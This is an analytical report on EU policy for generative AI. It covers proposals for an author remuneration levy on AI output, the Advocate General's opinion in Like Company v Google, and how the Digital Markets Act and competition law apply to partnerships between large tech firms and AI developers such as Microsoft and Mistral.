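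Paying authors whose works no AI company has used may also seem unfair. Drexl answers that they face the same competition from AI as other authors, and that a flat levy avoids disputes over which works a company used. Drexl describes the levy as a way to share the benefits of AI, and EU law already has similar arrangements, such as journalists' right to a share of what press publishers earn from online uses of their articles. This answer is reasonable if the levy is meant to compensate authors for being displaced by AI, but less convincing if it is meant to pay them for their contribution to AI, since some contributed far more than others.

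The levy also depends on knowing who is an author. *The Authorship Conundrum Caused by GenAI Output* (2026), a research paper from the institute, warns that human works have become practically impossible to tell from AI output. Collecting societies must pay all authors equally and may not pay people who hold no rights. If someone registers thousands of AI-generated songs as their own, a supplement to ordinary payouts would make the fraud more profitable. The paper discusses legal presumptions of authorship and duties to provide information, which could reduce the problem but would still depend partly on people telling the truth.

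Some authors do not want AI companies to use their work, however much they are paid. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* objects that compulsory schemes risk reducing authors' freedom to a mere claim for money. VG Wort, the German collecting society for writers, wants legislators to exclude AI training from the mining exception and let rightholders choose whether to license. Drexl's exception would take much of that choice away. Voluntary licences, however, may not benefit individual authors. Senftleben (2026), in *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung für Kreative*, expects AI companies to deal mainly with large publishers and producers, and notes that an author who sold all rights for a single fee may receive nothing from such deals.

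In 2021 the group said that those who want a new right must justify it, and Drexl's case also has to meet that standard. The danger to authors is plausible, but before setting a rate, a legislator would need evidence of how much income authors have lost to AI, and in which professions. Drexl also argues that AI developers need a steady supply of human work, which supports paying authors but does not show how many authors developers need.

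### Senftleben's levy and the German proposal

Senftleben has advocated a similar levy since at least 2022 and spoke at the same Munich symposium as Drexl. In Senftleben's version, AI providers would pay for output that would qualify for copyright if a human had made it. Collecting societies would distribute the money to authors and other rightholders, so publishers could benefit too. Drexl's version is simpler to administer because nobody has to judge whether AI output is original enough. In *Generative AI and Author Remuneration*, Senftleben also suggested using the money for social and cultural funds that improve authors' living and working conditions. These could help authors whose royalties have collapsed, whom Drexl's supplement would largely miss.

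The German government has since taken up the idea, proposing that AI providers pay when their systems generate content in the EU. Cornelißen (2026), in *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output*, reports that justice minister Stefanie Hubig outlined the plan on 9 November 2026. Providers would pay whether or not a work was recognisable in the output, and EU law would apply wherever they had trained the model. Both points match Drexl's proposal, but Senftleben had also argued for charging providers for output, so the match does not show whose work the government followed.

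*Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), from the European think tank Open Future, instead proposes a collective payment tied to the training of models. This links payment more closely to the use of works but does not directly address displacement.

### Like Company v Google

*Like Company v Google* is the Court of Justice's first case on generative AI and copyright. A Hungarian court asked the Court whether Google's Gemini chatbot infringes press publishers' rights when it uses their articles to answer questions. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, delivered an opinion on 3 November 2026.

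*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) treats the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing suggests that Google trained its models on Like Company's articles. Szpunar addresses them anyway but warns that some of the views are provisional. Szpunar accepts that training involves copying protected works. Under EU law, a copyright exception must be limited to special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm rightholders. Szpunar does not think these conditions require a different reading of the text and data mining exception.

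Gemini can also retrieve articles from the web and base its answers on them. Szpunar regards this as an online use of a press publication, which may require the publisher's permission depending on the circumstances. Existing law may therefore help news publishers whose articles a chatbot retrieves, but not illustrators who lose commissions to AI images that do not copy existing work.

The opinion does not bind the Court, which usually rules some months later. If the Court decides that the mining exception covers training, developers will be able to train without payment on lawfully accessible works whose rightholders have not opted out. A levy like Drexl's would then be one of the few ways to pay authors who have not opted out and whose works do not reappear in AI output.

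## Large platforms and AI partnerships under competition law

Many of the AI developers that would pay Drexl's levy depend on a few large technology companies for computing power, money and customers. The institute's scholars have looked at how the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and ordinary competition law could limit those companies' power.

### Duties fixed in advance

Under ordinary competition law, an authority must prove abuse case by case, and the company can reply that its conduct was efficient. Under the DMA, the European Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper for particular services. The company then has six months to comply with a fixed list of duties. For example, it must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers outside its app store, and it must ask users before combining their personal data across services.

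By April 2026, seven gatekeepers had 23 services between them, according to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). A year earlier, the Commission had fined Apple €500 million for breaching the first of these duties and Meta €200 million for breaching the second. Both companies have challenged the fines in court.

### Who should enforce the act

In their statement of 2 May 2023, Drexl and colleagues accepted that the EU needed uniform rules and central enforcement to prevent its internal market from fragmenting, but they worried about how the Digital Markets Act (DMA) would affect national law. Article 1(5) forbids member states to impose further obligations on gatekeepers to pursue the DMA's own goals of fairness and "contestability" (the realistic ability of newcomers to challenge an established platform). Both goals are broad, so the article could block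 many national laws. Article 1(6) keeps national competition law in force, but the group found its scope uncertain too.

If Article 1(5) of the DMA stops member states from applying their own bans on unfair contract terms to gatekeepers, a national ban could bind a small online marketplace but not Amazon. Jörg Hoffmann, one of the statement's eight authors, describes this danger in *European Digital Platform Regulation Risks Undermining Itself with Over-Centralization* (2023). He sets out the group's recommendations that courts read Article 1(5) narrowly and Article 1(6) as broadly as possible, and that private parties be able to enforce the DMA themselves. Otherwise, he warns, the DMA could displace national rules while the Commission enforces the DMA too weakly, leaving users with less protection than before.

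The case for central enforcement is good, and Hoffmann accepts part of it. Member states enforce the EU's data protection law separately, which has led to legal uncertainty and too little enforcement. The Commission adds that national regulation could have imposed 27 different sets of obligations on gatekeepers. CERRE's *DMA Regulatory Interplays* (2026) recommends EU-level solutions where conduct crosses borders, so that national remedies do not diverge. These arguments are strong where a duty affects the design of a product, because it would be impractical for Apple, for example, to run a different app store in each member state. They are weaker against private lawsuits, because national courts apply the same EU rules, although they may at first interpret them differently.

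Practice since 2023 has followed several of the recommendations. National competition law has continued to apply to gatekeepers. The German authority obtained commitments from Google's parent company, Alphabet, on car software and maps in April 2025, and issued a prohibition decision against Amazon in February 2026. The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) also describes an Italian consumer protection case in which Alphabet extended its commitments to the whole EU, so a national case can lead to a uniform result.

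National authorities help enforce the DMA itself. Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands lent staff to the Commission for its investigations, and Germany has given its competition authority the power to investigate breaches, as Franck (2025) explains in *Implementing and Enforcing the EU's Digital Gatekeeper Regulation*. Germany has also given its competition courts jurisdiction over private claims, according to Taylor Wessing (2024). The law firm Hausfeld notes in *Private enforcement of the Digital Markets Act* that claimants there do not have to prove that a gatekeeper dominates a market or that its conduct had harmful effects. Even so, the Commission said in April 2026 that private enforcement was still at an early stage.

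None of this shows that the institute persuaded anyone. The DMA already gave national authorities a supporting role when the group wrote its statement. The wording of Article 1(5) has not changed, and the Commission sees no need to amend the act.

### Competition as a discovery procedure

The DMA was written with app stores, search engines and social networks in mind, but much of large companies' power over AI developers comes from individual contracts. Microsoft has made such contracts with OpenAI and Mistral, and Google with Anthropic. The large company typically supplies computing power, data or money. The institute's paper *The Dilemma of AI Alliances* (2025) describes the risk that the large company will require more than payment in return, by imposing conditions on how the developer licenses its models or pursues innovation.

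Drexl and Kim (2025), in *AI Innovation Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, ask whether a partnership that reduces open-source releases of AI models should count as a breach of competition law. Open source roughly means that anyone may download, use and modify a model.

Their answer starts from a 1968 lecture in which the economist Friedrich Hayek described competition as a discovery procedure. Hayek argued that competition is valuable because nobody knows beforehand which products and methods will turn out best. For example, one AI developer may bet on small models that run on a phone, and another on large models that customers reach through the cloud. The success or failure of these bets produces knowledge that no company or authority had at the start.

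On this view, market shares and prices miss part of the harm because they describe products already on sale. A partnership might make a chatbot cheaper and leave every market share unchanged, while the developer abandons a line of research that its partner dislikes and customers never know what they have lost. *Innovation Ecosystems in Antitrust* (2026) observes that competition authorities usually allege harm to innovation alongside higher prices and lower quality, as the US Department of Justice did when it challenged the health insurer United's purchase of Change, a claims software company.

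Drexl and Kim want authorities to protect a developer's freedom to choose its own licensing model and innovation strategy against "undue restrictions" in cooperation agreements. A developer exercises this freedom when it stops publishing its models because it prefers to sell them. But a cloud supplier may take that freedom away if it insists that the developer stop publishing and the developer has no other supplier to turn to.

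Drexl and Kim argue that whether open-source release benefits innovation depends on which parts of a model a developer releases and on what conditions. Some companies advertise openness mainly to strengthen their own position, and keeping control of a model can be a legitimate competitive advantage. Drexl and Kim therefore reject fixed presumptions about any type of licence and want authorities to examine the context closely. They also concede that confidential contracts make AI partnerships hard to analyse, and that competition law still needs a more specific framework for assessing harm to dynamic competition, the rivalry to develop new products and methods.

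Much depends on what counts as undue. Every cooperation agreement restricts someone, and a company that pays for a training run may reasonably want a period of exclusivity to recover its money. If Hayek is right that nobody can predict which research path would have succeeded, the authority also cannot know whether closing one harmed society. Protecting the developer's freedom of choice avoids the need for that prediction, but the authority must still decide which limits on that freedom are justified to encourage investment.

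*Innovation on Rugged Technological Landscapes* describes how companies learn from earlier successes and failures, and may keep improving existing types of product instead of trying new ones. Innovation can then stall even though nobody has excluded a rival, so a shortage of new approaches does not prove that anyone restricted them.

### Microsoft and Mistral, clause by clause

Drexl and Kim examine two partnerships in detail, including Microsoft's with Mistral. Microsoft invested $16 million, and Mistral introduced its model Mistral Large first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, according to announcements and news reports from February 2024 cited in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026). Because the full contract is confidential, applying Drexl and Kim's reasoning to the known terms produces only a list of things to investigate.

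Microsoft also agreed to provide computing power for Mistral's models. This is harmless if Mistral can switch to another provider. An authority would need to know whether the contract required Mistral to buy a minimum amount from Azure or barred it from using other clouds, how long any such term lasted, and what switching would have cost. It should also ask what other cloud companies were offering at the time. The same questions matter more for OpenAI, which trained GPT-4 on Azure, as the Network Law Review notes.

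Microsoft's investment was small relative to Mistral's valuation, which was $14 billion in September 2025, when the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML took a major stake. Mistral evidently had other sources of money, so it is unlikely to have depended on Microsoft's. The authority would still have to check for conditions attached to the investment, such as a right to block later investors.

Drexl and Kim's question about open source matters most for access to models. Mistral had become known for models that anyone could download, but it did not publish Mistral Large when it announced the partnership. To find out why, a competition authority would want Mistral's release plans from before the negotiations, drafts of the contract, and internal messages about the decision. If Mistral had already planned to keep the model closed, the partnership did not restrict access to it.

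Start-ups may have an innocent reason to keep their models closed. One developer interviewed for *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) said that they are unlikely to open their models because paid access is their main product, whereas big companies have other services to sell. Mistral has since returned to releasing its large models openly, including Mistral Large 3 in December 2025. This is evidence against a lasting ban on open releases, but not against a temporary one.

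Merger control focuses on control rights (board seats, voting rights and vetoes over business decisions). Under Drexl and Kim's approach, these are only part of the evidence, because a clause requiring Microsoft's consent to an open release would limit Mistral's choices even if Microsoft had no vote. The EU ban on restrictive agreements can already cover such a clause, since it applies even when neither company controls the other. But the authority would have to prove that the clause restricted competition, which is difficult if the harm is that a product was never released.

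### The case for partnerships

The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), an American research centre, thinks the concern is exaggerated. In *AI Partnerships and Competition*, it argues that partnerships often help competition by giving start-ups the capital, infrastructure and distribution they need to grow. It points to new entrants, falling prices and increasing rivalry as signs that AI markets are healthy. *A 'Minority Report' on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* similarly describes the relationship between Microsoft and OpenAI as an efficient division of labour between a company with money and computers and a company that innovates.

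This is a serious objection, since a developer that cannot afford to train a model has no research path to protect. But it is an argument for partnerships in general, while Drexl and Kim object to particular restrictions within them. Falling prices do not show that a partnership needed a clause against open release. The large company might invest less without the clause, and an authority would have to find out whether it would.

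ICLE also warns that extending merger rules to partnerships that do not confer control would reduce legal certainty and deter useful deals. Drexl and Kim's approach has a similar weakness, because its test depends so heavily on context that it gives a start-up and its investor little guidance when they sign a contract.

Thibault Schrepel, a scholar of competition law and technology, proposes a more predictable test in the Network Law Review's *A Framework for Assessing the Competitiveness of AI Partnerships*, based on work with Alex "Sandy" Pentland. A successful AI model tends to benefit from increasing returns, so further investment brings in more than the average so far. Schrepel considers whether these returns improve the model. A deal that brings a developer unique data, or attracts applications and other developers to its model, is likely to help competition. A deal that mainly adds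 reputation or distribution is more likely to harm competition, because the model gains users without getting better.

The three approaches lead to different assessments of Mistral's launch on Azure. ICLE would count access to Microsoft's customers as a benefit. Under Schrepel's test, that access would be suspect, since distribution alone does not improve a model. Drexl and Kim would ask what Mistral had to give up for it.

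However, Schrepel's categories can be difficult to apply in practice. He acknowledges that more users usually bring more revenue and bargaining power, which a developer can use to obtain better data. For a small company like Mistral, distribution may therefore lead to a better model. His test also gives little weight to the developer's freedom, so a deal could pass even if it required the developer to abandon a rival project in exchange for excellent data.

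### What the authorities have decided

Competition authorities have mostly asked who controls the AI developer. In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority closed its inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. It found that Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019 but had not since gained control of the company, so there was no new merger to review. It had cleared Microsoft's partnership with Mistral on similar jurisdictional grounds in May 2024. Drexl and Kim see these decisions as evidence that traditional competition law is poorly equipped for such partnerships. The decisions settled only whether merger rules applied, not whether the contracts were harmful.

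The same gap appears when a large company hires a start-up's key staff without buying the start-up. Gatekeepers must tell the European Commission about planned acquisitions in the digital sector, and they sent it 36 notices in 2025, up from 16 in 2024. Many concerned AI, and several covered such hiring deals. The Commission says it must decide case by case whether these deals count as mergers.

The Commission's own AI cases deal with access to platforms. In December 2025 it opened an investigation into a Meta policy that shut other companies' AI assistants out of WhatsApp, and in April 2026 it sent Meta a second set of charges, seeking interim measures. The Commission is also investigating Google's use of online content for AI. The WhatsApp case fits Drexl and Kim's concern quite well, because an independent developer loses a way to test its product with users. It is also easier to prove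 than a hidden contract term, since Meta announced the policy.

Because ordinary enforcement often comes too late, Drexl and Kim call for a reform of the DMA and perhaps a new competition tool to protect free choice and access in AI markets. Kirkwood (2026) reports in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* that many respondents to the Commission's review also wanted the act to cover more of AI and cloud computing. The Commission declined to amend the act but said it would consider whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants, a category the act already contains.

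The DMA may become more relevant to the partnerships through cloud computing. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether to designate Microsoft and Amazon as gatekeepers for their cloud services. Designation would give Microsoft fixed duties towards companies that use Azure, including AI developers, though the existing duties were not designed for clauses about open-source release. In parallel, the Commission is investigating whether the duties suit cloud services, including whether they deal with unbalanced contract terms. It must report on this second investigation by May 2027 and may then propose new obligations.
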